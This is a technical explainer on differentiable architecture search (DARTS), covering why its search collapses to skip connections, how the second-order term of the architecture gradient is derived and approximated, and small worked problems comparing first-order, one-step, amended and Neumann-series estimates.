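# The second-order gradient term in differentiable architecture search, and whether dropping it causes collapse

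## How differentiable architecture search works and what its collapse looks like

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. For an image classifier, an algorithm chooses how many layers to use, what each layer computes and which layers feed which, by searching a large set of possible designs for one that classifies well. Differentiable architecture search makes these choices by gradient descent, the method that also trains a network's weights. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would change the error, then moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the error. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind. A later survey, *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (Heuillet, Nasser and colleagues, 2023), classed 62% of the methods it covered as derivatives of DARTS.

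A well-known problem with DARTS is that, if it runs long enough, it often produces a network made almost entirely of skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged. Such a network classifies poorly. One suspected cause of this collapse is that most implementations leave the second-order term out of the gradient.

### Why the search used to cost thousands of GPU-days

*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) traces the modern field to a system that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published in 2017. A controller network proposed an architecture, the system trained it, and the controller used the architecture's accuracy on validation data as a reward to improve its next proposals. Evolutionary searches replaced the controller with mutation and selection over a population of architectures. Both methods had to train each architecture to evaluate it,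 and the resulting score didn't directly show which part of the design to change.

Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with NASNet, a reinforcement-learning search that took 2,000 GPU-days, and AmoebaNet, an evolutionary search that took 3,150. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. Four complete DARTS searches took between 1.5 and 4 GPU-days in total, plus about a day to pick the best result.

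DARTS achieves this saving through two changes. First, it trains one large network, the supernet, which contains every candidate operation at every position, so all candidate architectures share a single set of weights. Second, it makes the choice among candidates continuous rather than yes-or-no, so gradient descent can optimize it.

### From a graph of candidates to one architecture

The search designs only two small modules, called cells, and the final network is a stack of copies of them.

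A cell is a graph with seven nodes. Each node holds a feature map, the grid of numbers that a layer computes from an image. Two input nodes receive the outputs of the two preceding cells, four are intermediate nodes, and the last joins the four intermediate results into the cell's output. Each intermediate node sums what arrives along its edges from both input nodes and all earlier intermediate nodes, which makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 edges in total. Normal cells keep the height and width of the feature map, while the two reduction cells, at one third and two thirds of the network's depth, halve them. All normal cells share one design, and both reduction cells share another.

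Liu and colleagues offered eight candidate operations for each edge. Four are convolutions of different sizes and spacings, which slide small filters of trainable weights over the feature map. The other four have no trainable weights. Two of these are pooling operations, which replace each position with the maximum or the average of its neighbourhood. The remaining two are the skip connection and the zero operation, which is equivalent to having no edge. Each intermediate node keeps two incoming edges in the finished design. Liu and colleagues counted about 10⁹ possible cells under this rule, and so about 10¹⁸ pairs of a normal and a reduction cell.

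During the search every edge carries all eight operations at once. Each operation *o* on an edge has its own architecture parameter α_o, and the edge's output is a weighted sum of what the operations produce:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

The fraction is the softmax function. It turns any list of numbers into positive mixing weights that add up to one.

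Suppose an edge has only three candidates, and the search has brought their parameters to 0.2 for a 3×3 convolution, −0.3 for max pooling and 0.5 for the skip connection. The exponentials are 1.221, 0.741 and 1.649, which sum to 3.611. Dividing each by the sum gives mixing weights of 0.338, 0.205 and 0.457. The edge outputs 0.338 times the convolution's result, plus 0.205 times the pooled input, plus 0.457 times the input itself.

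When the search ends, discretisation replaces this mixture with a single operation. The skip connection has the largest mixing weight, so it stays and the other two operations are removed, although together they supplied 54% of the output. If the convolution's parameter had been 0.6 instead of 0.2, its mixing weight would have been 0.433, against 0.391 for the skip connection and 0.176 for the third operation, and the convolution would have stayed. Each intermediate node then keeps only the two incoming edges whose best operations have the largest mixing weights. If the node in the example has two other edges, with best operations at 0.52 and 0.40, it keeps the edges at 0.52 and 0.457 and drops the one at 0.40.

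The zero operation is part of the mixture but cannot be selected for an edge. Liu and colleagues excluded it from selection partly because they wanted a fixed number of real inputs per node, for a fair comparison with earlier methods, and partly because its mixing weight only scales the node's output. Batch normalisation, which rescales feature maps to a standard range, cancels that scaling. As a result, when the zero operation holds nearly all of the mixture, another operation is selected with a tiny share.

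### Two nested problems and one loop

The supernet contains two kinds of adjustable number. The network weights, w, are the ordinary trainable weights inside the operations, and the architecture parameters, α, set the mixtures. DARTS fits w to training data and α to separate validation data. In both cases the aim is a low loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifications are. Written out, the problem is

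$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha),\,\alpha\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}\; L_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

Here w*(α) stands for the weights that minimise the training loss for a given α. Because one minimisation sits inside the other, this is called a bilevel problem. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe such problems as a game between a leader and a follower, in which the leader must account for the follower's best reply to every possible move. They name architecture search as a prime example. In this case, the leader's move is α and the follower's best reply is w*(α).

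The best weights change with α because they are suited to a particular mixture of operations. Suppose the skip connection's share in the example rises from 0.457 to 0.9. The convolution's result now makes up only a few per cent of the edge's output, and filters that suited a one-third share are unlikely to suit this one. Later layers also need different weights, because they were fitted to a blend of filtered and unfiltered input and now receive mostly unfiltered input. A fair test of the new α would train all of these weights to convergence first. As Shukla and colleagues point out, a search that scores architectures with half-trained weights can favour designs that look promising during training but generalise badly.

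Liu and colleagues also tested whether the separate validation data mattered. They fitted α and w together on all the data, in two ways, and the resulting cells had test errors of 4.16% and 3.56%. Random search did better, at 3.29%, and DARTS with the nested formulation did better still. They hypothesized that α overfits when it is fitted to the same images as the weights.

Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the supernet to completion after every small change of α. DARTS alternates instead:

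1. Take a batch of validation images and move α one small step in the direction that lowers the validation loss.
2. Take a batch of training images and move w one small step in the direction that lowers the training loss.

In the standard set-up, the supernet has eight cells, each batch holds 64 images, and the loop runs for 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). Each half of the data has 25,000 images, so the loop runs for about 19,500 rounds. All α start at zero, so every operation begins with an equal share of its edge. A search takes about a day on one processor.

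Since w moves only one step for each step of α, the weights in the supernet are never quite w*(α). The architecture gradient, the exact derivative of the validation loss with respect to α, has two parts. The direct term measures how the loss changes when the mixture changes and the weights stay fixed. The disputed second-order term accounts for how w*(α) would change with the mixture. First-order DARTS sets the second-order term to zero, and second-order DARTS estimates it from a single training step.

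After discretisation, Liu and colleagues discarded the supernet's weights, stacked the chosen cells into a larger network of 20 cells, and trained it from random weights for 600 epochs before measuring its accuracy on test images. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of optimisation models, describes retraining as necessary because weights shared by many architectures cannot be used to evaluate one of them independently.

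### The collapsed cell

Bi, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing DARTS with Amended Gradient Estimation on Architectural Parameters*, ran the search for 200 epochs instead of 50. The resulting normal cell had a skip connection on every edge. By then, the zero operation had 0.95 of the mixing weight on most edges of the normal cells, and the skip connection had 30% to 70% of the remainder. So the skip connections chosen on those edges had about 1.5% to 3.5% of the total weight.

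A normal cell made only of skip connections computes almost nothing. A convolution combines each pixel with its neighbours through trained filters, and a stack of convolutions can build up from edges and textures to the shapes of objects. A skip connection only copies its input, so every intermediate node in such a cell is a sum of copies of the cell's two inputs, and the four nodes differ only in how many copies of each they add. Eighteen of the twenty cells in the retrained network are normal cells. The network still has some trainable weights elsewhere, for instance in the 1×1 convolutions that DARTS inserts where cells join, but a 1×1 convolution works on one position at a time and cannot relate a pixel to its neighbours. Heuillet and colleagues make the more general point that an operation without weights has a limited ability to learn representations of data.

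Even a partial collapse measurably reduces the number of parameters. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS in a small search space where each edge offers a convolution or a skip connection. The standard search produced networks with 0.86 to 0.97 million parameters, while searches with stronger regularisation produced networks with 1.21 to 1.44 million.

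Residual networks, among the most successful hand-designed architectures, run skip connections alongside convolutions, so a skip connection is not a defect in itself. Skip connections become a problem when they make up too much of an architecture, though there is no sharp threshold. DARTS+, a variant that halts the search early, stops as soon as two skip connections appear in a normal cell, according to *Designing Compact Neural Architectures via Neuron Gating and Mixed Activation* (2026). From here on, "collapse" means that operations without trainable weights, mostly skip connections, fill the chosen architecture and that its accuracy after retraining falls.

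In the long searches run by Bi and colleagues, the supernet's validation accuracy kept rising while the architectures discretised from it got worse. Zela and colleagues saw the same divergence. Because the validation loss that DARTS minimises keeps improving, an engineer who monitors only that loss sees no sign of the collapse and has no reason to stop the search.

### The test beds

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The search splits the 50,000 training images into equal halves, one for w and one for α. The other 10,000 are only for the final test. The experiments differ mainly in their search space.

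| Search space | Candidate operations on each edge | Size or construction |
|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS space | Four convolutions, two poolings, skip connection, zero | About 10¹⁸ architectures |
| S1 | Two, which differ from edge to edge | The survivors of two preliminary DARTS runs |
| S2 | 3×3 separable convolution, skip connection | Part of the original space |
| S3 | 3×3 separable convolution, skip connection, zero | Part of the original space |
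| S4 | 3×3 separable convolution, noise | Built to expose the failure |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions, average pooling, skip connection, zero | 15,625 architectures, all trained in advance |

Zela and colleagues built the search spaces S1 to S4 and ran DARTS on them with its original settings. These spaces are convenient because DARTS fails on them within the usual 50 epochs. S1, S2 and S3 are subsets of the original space and should be easier to search because they are smaller, yet DARTS chose skip connections for almost all the edges. S4 includes a noise operation that replaces the input with random numbers, which can only do harm, and DARTS still chose it for five of the eight operations in the normal cell. S4 has no skip connections, so a special advantage of skip connections cannot explain this result.

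*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) defines a search space whose cell has four nodes and six edges, each with five candidate operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures. Dong and Yang trained every one of them on three image datasets and published the results, so researchers can look up an architecture's accuracy instead of retraining it. The best architecture reaches 94.37% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a hand-designed residual network reaches 93.97%, which shows how well skip connections can work when combined with convolutions. Both first-order and second-order DARTS ended in the cell whose edges are all skip connections. Dong and Yang suggested that this happened because Liu and colleagues had chosen the algorithm's settings for a different search space.

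### Where the method stands, and the open question

Architecture search has since spread beyond small image classifiers. Shukla and colleagues describe a shift towards large language models and multimodal models, searches guided by a language model, and "zero-cost" scores that rate a network before any training. Gradient-based search remains one of the main families, but it still has a reputation for unreliability. Subbotko (2026), in *MIDAS*, blames instability for its limited adoption and tests a new variant on the same DARTS space, S1–S4 and NAS-Bench-201. In that paper's comparison on the original space, the gradient-based methods all score between 97.00% and 97.51% on CIFAR-10, with first-order DARTS at the bottom, so years of variants have brought only about half a percentage point of improvement. The differences are larger where plain DARTS collapses.

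Researchers disagree about why the search collapses. Bi and colleagues hold that both versions of DARTS compute the architecture gradient inaccurately and that the errors build up until α reaches a degenerate solution. This would explain why the search goes wrong, but they admit that they cannot explain why it always ends in the skip connection. Zela and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to α overfitting the validation data and settling where the validation loss curves sharply. Heuillet and colleagues relay a third explanation, in which skip connections speed up the supernet's early training and the softmax lets them gain weight only by reducing the weight of the other operations. Each explanation could be partly right, but they imply different fixes. It is unclear whether the search collapses because first-order DARTS omits the second-order term, because second-order DARTS estimates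 it badly, or for some reason that a correct term would not remove.

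## The second-order term and what each approximation puts in its place

The second-order term is the part of the architecture gradient that arises because the optimal weights change with α. Shukla and colleagues describe it as the effect of α on the validation loss through the optimal weights. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026), which applies a similar search to large pretrained vision models, calls it the response term.

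### Deriving the term

The chain rule splits the derivative of the validation loss into the direct term and the second-order term:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}L_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)=\underbrace{\nabla_\alpha L_{val}}_{g_1}+\underbrace{\nabla_\alpha w^*(\alpha)\cdot\nabla_w L_{val}}_{g_2}$$

The symbol ∇ stands for a list of derivatives, one for each architecture parameter or each weight, and everything on the right is evaluated at w = w*(α). The direct term g1 is easy to compute, because standard software differentiates a loss with respect to α in one backward pass. The factor ∇α w*(α) is how much each of the best weights would change if each architecture parameter changed. It is difficult to compute because w*(α) can only be found by training, so there is no formula to differentiate.

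Bi and colleagues get around this with a fact that holds for every α. The weights w*(α) minimise the training loss, so the slope of the training loss with respect to the weights is zero there:

$$\nabla_w L_{train}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)=0$$

Since this is true at every α and not only at the current one, the left side stays at zero as α changes, and its derivative with respect to α is zero too. α appears on the left side twice, once directly and once inside w*(α), so the chain rule again produces two pieces:

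$$\nabla^2_{\alpha,w}L_{train}+\nabla_\alpha w^*(\alpha)\cdot H=0$$

Here H is the weight Hessian, which describes how the training loss curves around w*. The equation describes a balance. When α changes, the old weights are no longer at the bottom of the training loss, and they must move until the slope is zero again. Solving for the movement and putting it into g2 gives

$$g_2=-\,\nabla^2_{\alpha,w}L_{train}\cdot H^{-1}\cdot\nabla_w L_{val}$$

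This is exact as long as H has an inverse.

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. The validation gradient ∇w L_val gives, for each weight, the rate at which the validation loss would change if that weight moved. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for how far the weights must move to bring the training gradient back to zero after α changes. They have to move farther where the training loss curves less. The mixed second derivative has an entry for every pair of an architecture parameter and a weight, which measures how much a change in the parameter changes the slope of the training loss with respect to that weight. The minus sign is there because the weights move downhill, against the slope that the change in α has created.

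Nobody computes g2 directly because the matrices involved are too large. With 14 edges, eight operations and two cell designs, DARTS has 224 architecture parameters. Bi and colleagues put the number of weights at over one million. The mixed second derivative therefore has more than 224 million entries. H has more than a trillion, which would take up about four terabytes at four bytes each, and it would still have to be inverted.

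### When the term is zero

Because g2 is a product, it vanishes if either of its outer factors does.

The validation gradient is zero at w* when the weights that are best for the training images are also best for the validation images. This is guaranteed if both losses use the same images, because then they are the same function, and first-order DARTS with fully trained weights would compute the exact architecture gradient. But DARTS uses 25,000 images for training and a different 25,000 for validation. The weights adapt to peculiarities of the training images, and slightly different weights would be best for the validation images. The validation gradient measures this mismatch, so g2 matters most when the best weights for the two sets differ.

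The mixed second derivative is zero when α doesn't affect the gradient of the training loss with respect to the network weights. In a supernet, α does affect this gradient, because it sets how much each convolution contributes to its edge and therefore how strongly the training loss depends on that convolution's filters. Even the skip connection's parameter affects it, because increasing the skip connection's share of the softmax reduces the shares of the other operations on the edge.

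The product can also be zero if the weights happen to move in a direction that leaves the validation loss unchanged, but there is no reason to expect this throughout a search.

### A mistaken remark in the DARTS paper

Liu and colleagues avoided the inner problem by taking one training step and treating the result as w*(α). If w is the current set of weights and ξ is the size of the step, the stepped weights are w′ = w − ξ∇w L_train(w, α). Differentiating the validation loss at w′ gives the gradient that second-order DARTS follows, which is equation 7 in their paper:

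$$\nabla_\alpha L_{val}(w',\alpha)-\xi\,\nabla^2_{\alpha,w}L_{train}(w,\alpha)\cdot\nabla_{w'}L_{val}(w',\alpha)$$

"DARTS: Differentiable Architecture Search" states that if w is already a local optimum of the training loss, so that ∇w L_train = 0, its second-order gradient reduces to the first-order gradient. This contradicts the paper's own equation. When ∇w L_train = 0, w′ = w and the first part of the equation becomes the first-order gradient. The second part becomes −ξ times the mixed second derivative of L_train times ∇w L_val, and the condition ∇w L_train = 0 doesn't make either of these derivatives zero.

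The mistake is to substitute the value of w′ before differentiating. The training step is zero at the current α but would not be at a slightly different α, so its derivative with respect to α can be nonzero.

The derivation of g2 assumes that the weights have already reached w*. The remark instead implies that the second-order term compensates for unfinished training and fades as the weights approach w*. Bi and colleagues made this objection in an appendix, with a one-weight example in which the direct term alone has the wrong sign.

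### What stands in for the inverse Hessian

Practical methods keep the two outer factors and replace H⁻¹ with something easier to compute. In *iDARTS*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2021) compared equation 7 with the exact formula and noted that second-order DARTS replaces H⁻¹ with a constant times the identity matrix I, and multiplying a vector by this matrix leaves its direction unchanged. Their own method uses the first few terms of a Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1/x = 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + …. Bi and colleagues replace H⁻¹ with ηH, where η is a small coefficient. Another common choice in bilevel optimisation is a damped inverse, which adds a small constant ε to every curvature before inverting.

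If the training loss has curvature λ along a direction in weight space, multiplying a vector in that direction by H scales it by λ, and multiplying it by H⁻¹ divides it by λ. The last column gives each approximation's replacement for H⁻¹ as a fraction of the correct value, 1/λ.

| Method | In place of H⁻¹ | Fraction of the true correction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First-order DARTS | 0 | 0 |
| Second-order DARTS | ξI | ξλ |
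| Amended gradient | ηH | ηλ² |
| Neumann series with K + 1 terms | γ Σ (I − γH)ᵏ, k from 0 to K | 1 − (1 − γλ)ᴷ⁺¹ |
| Damped inverse | (H + εI)⁻¹ | λ / (λ + ε) |

When α changes, the minimum of the training loss moves, and the single gradient step in second-order DARTS covers a fraction ξλ of the distance to the new minimum along a direction with curvature λ. Liu and colleagues suggest setting ξ to the learning rate of the weights, which starts at 0.025. Along a direction with curvature 1, second-order DARTS then recovers 2.5% of the true correction. It is accurate at a curvature of 40 and overshoots above that. If the learning rate falls during the search, as it usually does in training, the recovered fraction falls too, so late in a search second-order DARTS is close to first-order DARTS.

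A Neumann series with K = 0 is the same as the DARTS estimate with γ = ξ, and each further term adds the effect of roughly one more training step. The next table applies the formulas with ξ = γ = 0.025 and η = 0.1, the value Bi and colleagues chose.

| Replacement | Curvature 0.1 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step estimate | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Neumann series, 10 terms | 2.5% | 22% | 94% |
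| Neumann series, 100 terms | 22% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| Amended gradient | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000% |

The one-step estimate keeps a much larger share of the correction in steep directions than in shallow ones, so overall it may point in a different direction from g2. Extra Neumann terms reduce this distortion, but slowly where the curvature is low. For the series, Zhang and colleagues require γ to be smaller than one divided by the largest curvature. Where training hasn't reached a minimum, some curvatures can be negative, and the terms grow along those directions instead of shrinking.

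The amended gradient distorts g2 more, because it multiplies by the curvature where the exact formula divides by it. Bi and colleagues defend it with a proof that the angle between their estimate and the true g2 never exceeds 90°, a property that second-order DARTS lacks. The proof has a gap, because one step relies on an inequality that they say holds "in most cases". A small example disproves the general claim. Suppose one architecture parameter pushes equally on two weights with curvatures 1 and 10, and the validation gradient is (1, −0.5). The exact term is then −(1 − 0.05) = −0.95, while the amended term is −η(1 − 5) = +4η, which has the opposite sign. The one-step estimate, −0.5ξ, has the correct sign here, although other validation gradients would give both estimates the wrong sign.

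Even a valid proof about g2 would not guarantee that the full architecture gradient points the right way. If g1 and g2 have opposite signs and g2 is larger in magnitude, an estimate of g2 with the right sign can still be too small to outweigh g1, so α moves in the wrong direction. Replacing H⁻¹ with ηH therefore has to be justified by results from real searches.

### Computing the products without the matrices

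Every method in the table except first-order DARTS has to multiply the mixed second derivative by a vector v with one entry per weight. In second-order DARTS, v is the validation gradient at w′. Storing the matrix isn't necessary, because the product has a direct interpretation: it is the rate at which the training loss's gradient with respect to α changes as the weights move along v. Liu and colleagues measure this rate by moving the weights a short distance in both directions, to w⁺ = w + εv and w⁻ = w − εv, where ε is now the size of the shift:

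$$\nabla^2_{\alpha,w}L_{train}\cdot v\approx\frac{\nabla_\alpha L_{train}(w^+,\alpha)-\nabla_\alpha L_{train}(w^-,\alpha)}{2\varepsilon}$$

They set ε to 0.01 divided by the length of v, so the weights always shift by 0.01, however large the validation gradient is. The supplementary materials for *ZARTS* (2022), a search method that avoids differentiating w*(α), include a proof that this is an ordinary central difference along a unit vector.

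One architecture update in second-order DARTS then goes as follows:

1. Compute the training gradient and take a trial step from w to w′.
2. Compute the validation gradient at w′, with respect to both α and the weights.
3. Shift the original weights to w⁺ and w⁻, and compute the training loss's gradient with respect to α at each.
4. Subtract the two, divide by 2ε, multiply by ξ, and subtract the result from the direct term.

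Liu and colleagues say the estimate reduces computation from an amount proportional to the number of architecture parameters times the number of weights to an amount proportional to their sum. It still needs four forward and backward passes, where first-order DARTS needs one. The weight update that follows adds one more in either version, so each round takes five passes in second-order DARTS and two in first-order. The ratio of 2.5 agrees with the search times that Bi and colleagues list, 1.0 GPU-days for second-order DARTS and 0.4 for first-order.

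The amended gradient uses the same finite-difference approximation twice. Bi and colleagues first compare the training gradients at two shifted sets of weights to get H times the validation gradient, then shift the weights along that result to get its product with the mixed second derivative. They skip the trial step, so the total computation is about the same as for second-order DARTS. Each extra term in the Neumann series requires another product of H with a vector.

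Zhang and colleagues also considered differentiating through the whole sequence of training steps. The memory this needs grows with the number of steps, because the computer has to store every intermediate state. Their series needs only the final weights. They show that if the weights have already settled, the truncated series gives the same gradient as differentiating through the last K steps, with 1/K of the memory.

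The one-step estimate remains the usual choice. *Designing Compact Neural Architectures via Neuron Gating and Mixed Activation*, from August 2026, presents this estimate, computed with finite differences, as the standard approximation. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* computes its Hessian products with a second backward pass instead of finite differences, which uses extra memory. It also describes an iterative method of solving for the full inverse but does not use it in the main training loop.

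### Unfinished weights and a missing response

The DARTS gradient differs from the exact one for two reasons. The search evaluates its derivatives at partly trained weights w instead of w*(α). It also ignores most of how w*(α) changes with α, so the response term is missing or badly estimated. *Efficient Curvature-Aware Hypergradient Approximation for Bilevel Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction. A good estimate requires solving the inner problem and multiplying a vector by the inverse Hessian, and most methods treat these as separate tasks even though both depend on the same Hessian.

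Fixing one error doesn't fix the other. If first-order DARTS trained its weights to convergence before every change of α, its direct term would be exact, but its gradient would still be wrong by the whole of g2. If a search used the exact inverse of H with half-trained weights, it still wouldn't compute the architecture gradient, because the formula for g2 requires ∇w L_train to be zero, and it isn't zero at those weights. Second-order DARTS slightly reduces both errors. Its trial step brings the weights a little closer to w*, and its ξI term includes a small part of the response.

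More training between changes of α should cure collapse without any second-order term if unfinished weights are the only cause, but it would not help if the only cause is the missing response. iDARTS adds both training steps and Neumann terms, so an experiment would have to vary them separately to show which one produces an improvement over DARTS. ZARTS captures the response without calculating any derivative of w*(α). It tries several small changes to α, trains the weights for ten iterations after each, and compares the resulting losses. These losses reflect only as much of the response as occurs within ten iterations.

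### Where the derivation breaks down

Bi and colleagues state that H is positive-definite, which means that the training loss curves upwards in every direction around w*. This is doubtful for a large network. A supernet has over a million weights and is trained on 25,000 images, so many different sets of weights can fit the images equally well. These sets are often connected by paths along which the training loss doesn't change. The curvature along such a path is zero, so H has no inverse and the best weights w*(α) are not unique.

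Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, list architecture search among the problems with this property. They show that when H has no inverse, the balance equation has infinitely many solutions for the movement of the weights, because adding any movement along a flat direction to one solution gives another. They take the smallest solution, which comes from the pseudoinverse. This inverts H along directions with curvature and gives zero along flat ones. They put "exact" in quotation marks when they describe the resulting gradient, because taking the smallest solution is a convention.

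Conventions of this kind are older than architecture search. Pujara and Sinha describe an optimistic convention, in which the follower picks whichever of its equally good replies is best for the leader, and a pessimistic one, in which it picks the worst. DARTS instead uses whichever weights the optimiser has reached.

*Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) reports that if the inner loss is merely convex, with no minimum amount of curvature, the outer objective can jump and may have no stationary point (a point where its gradient is zero). *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) also reports that this discontinuity can occur. The outer objective has no gradient at a jump, so the sum of g1 and g2 cannot be its gradient there.

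Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-differentiate*, obtained a more encouraging result for losses whose minimisers form a smooth, connected surface. They adopt the optimistic convention and assume that the training loss rises at a definite rate as the weights leave the surface. If exactly one point on the surface gives the lowest validation loss, the outer objective is differentiable, and its gradient is the formula above with the pseudoinverse of H in place of H⁻¹. If two points tie, a small change in α can switch the choice between them and leave a kink in the objective. They construct an example with infinitely many kinks in an arbitrarily small interval.

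This theorem is hard to apply to DARTS. At the point on the surface with the lowest validation loss, the validation gradient has no component along the surface. Movement along the surface therefore has no first-order effect on the validation loss, and the pseudoinverse can safely omit it. But DARTS doesn't look for that point, and at the weights it uses, moving along a flat direction can change the validation loss. H contains no information about how far the weights will move in that direction.

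Flat directions also weaken the guarantee behind iDARTS. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their series that is proportional to (1 − γμ)ᴷ⁺¹/μ, where μ is the lowest curvature near w*. As μ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit and adding terms hardly reduces it. They suggest that a suitable learning rate can secure the curvature they need, but a learning rate doesn't change the shape of the loss. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does add curvature in every direction, but a coefficient of 0.0003 gives a flat direction a curvature of only about 0.0003. The one-step estimate with ξ = 0.025 then recovers less than a thousandth of a per cent of the correction in that direction.

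Vicol and colleagues found that truncating the series behaves much like damping, with ε roughly equal to 1/(γK). For γ = 0.025 and K = 10, this gives ε = 4, so the series largely leaves out directions whose curvature is well below 4. The truncated series therefore solves a slightly different problem, but it can be more stable than the exact term in a network with many nearly flat directions, because the full inverse would greatly amplify the noise in those directions.

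Vicol and colleagues also identify a problem that no replacement for H⁻¹ can fix. DARTS never restarts the weights when α changes, so the weights depend on every earlier α in the search. This can matter a great deal when the inner loss has flat directions, because full training may not lead to the same w* from every starting point, as it would with a strongly curved loss. They tested this on dataset distillation, where the outer variable is a synthetic training example and the goal is a classifier that works on the original images. On handwritten digits, with one synthetic example, a linear classifier whose weights were never restarted reached 90.8% accuracy. Retrained from scratch on the final example, it reached 12.9%. When they restarted the weights before every outer step, it reached 30.7%. These figures don't transfer to DARTS, because architecture parameters are not images, but a supernet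 that scores well while its final architecture retrains badly fits the same pattern.

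## Small problems with known answers

Nobody can compute the exact architecture gradient of a supernet, so nobody can directly measure an estimate's error. With only one or two weights, the exact gradient takes a few lines of algebra. The three problems below keep the weights at w*(α), so every error comes from how an estimate treats the weights' response to α, not from unfinished training. The first two problems, with their true and first-order gradients, come from published papers. The results for the other estimates and the whole third problem are original calculations, short enough to check by hand.

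### A search that stops in the wrong place

Liu and colleagues illustrate DARTS with one architecture parameter and one weight:

$$L_{val}=\alpha w-2\alpha+1,\qquad L_{train}=w^2-2\alpha w+\alpha^2=(w-\alpha)^2$$

The training loss is lowest at w = α, so w*(α) = α. Putting this into the validation loss gives α² − 2α + 1 = (α − 1)². The optimum is therefore α = 1, and the exact gradient is 2α − 2.

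This gradient is the sum of the usual two terms. The direct term g1 is the derivative of the validation loss with respect to α with w fixed, which is w − 2, or α − 2 at the trained weight. The second-order term g2 is α, because the trained weight rises by one for each unit of α and the validation loss rises by α for each unit of w.

First-order DARTS follows only α − 2 and stops at α = 2, where the validation loss is 1. *RARTS* (2020), which proposes a different search method, calls this point a spurious equilibrium. If the search starts at α = 0, the validation loss falls from 1 to its minimum at α = 1, then rises back to 1 as α approaches 2. Between 1 and 2 the first-order gradient has the wrong sign, because g2 is positive there and larger in magnitude than the negative g1.

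More training between the updates of α would not move the resting point, since the weight there is already exactly w*. *RARTS* also examines MiLeNAS, a variant of DARTS that updates α on a mixture of the training and validation losses, and finds the same false equilibrium. Adding the training loss does not move the equilibrium because its direct derivative with respect to α, 2α − 2w, is zero at w = α.

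Liu and colleagues conclude from their runs that a suitable ξ "helps to converge to a better local optimum". But the outer problem has only one optimum, and it isn't α = 2, where the exact gradient is 2. The example also contradicts their remark that the second-order estimate reduces to the first-order one at trained weights, because the two still differ there by 2ξα.

Second-order DARTS stops where α − 2 + 2ξα = 0, which gives α = 2/(1 + 2ξ). More generally, an estimate that recovers a fraction f of g2 stops at α = 2/(1 + f). The training loss has curvature 2, so the formulas for the recovered fractions give the following results.

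| Estimate | Fraction of g2 recovered | Final α | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| One-step, ξ = 0.025 | 0.05 | 1.905 | 0.819 |
| Amended, η = 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.429 | 0.184 |
| Neumann, γ = 0.025, 10 terms | 0.40 | 1.427 | 0.183 |
| Neumann, γ = 0.025, 100 terms | 0.99 | 1.003 | Below 0.001 |
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At its usual setting, second-order DARTS removes less than a tenth of the error in α. It would be exact at ξ = 0.5, which is twenty times the initial learning rate of the weights, and would stop short of the optimum at larger values. If ξ follows that learning rate down to zero, the point where α settles moves from 1.905 back to 2.

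### A search that runs away

The error can also be worse than a misplaced stopping point. Bi and colleagues use the loss (wx − α)², where wx can be read as a prediction and α as its target, with x = 1 in training and x = 2 in validation. As before, training gives w*(α) = α. The validation loss is (2w − α)², which becomes α² at the trained weight, so the optimum is α = 0 and the exact gradient is 2α.

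Suppose α is 1. The trained weight is then 1, the prediction on the validation example is 2, and the target is 1. If the weight stays fixed, raising α brings the target closer to the prediction, so the loss falls. The direct term is −2α, so first-order descent raises α. After retraining, however, the weight also rises, and the prediction rises twice as much as the target. The second-order term, 4α, accounts for this response and is larger in magnitude than the direct term.

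The first-order gradient is therefore exactly the negative of the true gradient at every α, so a search that starts on either side of the optimum moves away from it and never stops.

The gradient has the right sign only if the estimate recovers more than half of g2. The one-step gradient is (8ξ − 2)α, so ξ must be above 0.25, ten times the usual initial value. The amended gradient is (16η − 2)α, so η must be above 0.125. A Neumann series with γ = 0.025 needs 14 terms. In the next table, each search starts at α = 1 and takes ten gradient steps of size 0.1.

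| Gradient followed | α after ten steps | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, −2α | 6.19 | 38.3 |
| One-step with ξ = 0.025, −1.8α | 5.23 | 27.4 |
| Amended with η = 0.1, −0.4α | 1.48 | 2.19 |
| Amended with η = 0.2, 1.2α | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Exact, 2α | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Bi and colleagues ran this problem with and without their amended term, updating the weight and α together. The search converged with the term. Without it, the validation loss fell at first, because the weight was improving from a poor starting value, and then grew without limit. They don't give η for this run, but with ordinary gradient steps it would have to exceed 0.125 for the search to converge. The value they chose for their image searches, 0.1, would slow the growth in loss without stopping it.

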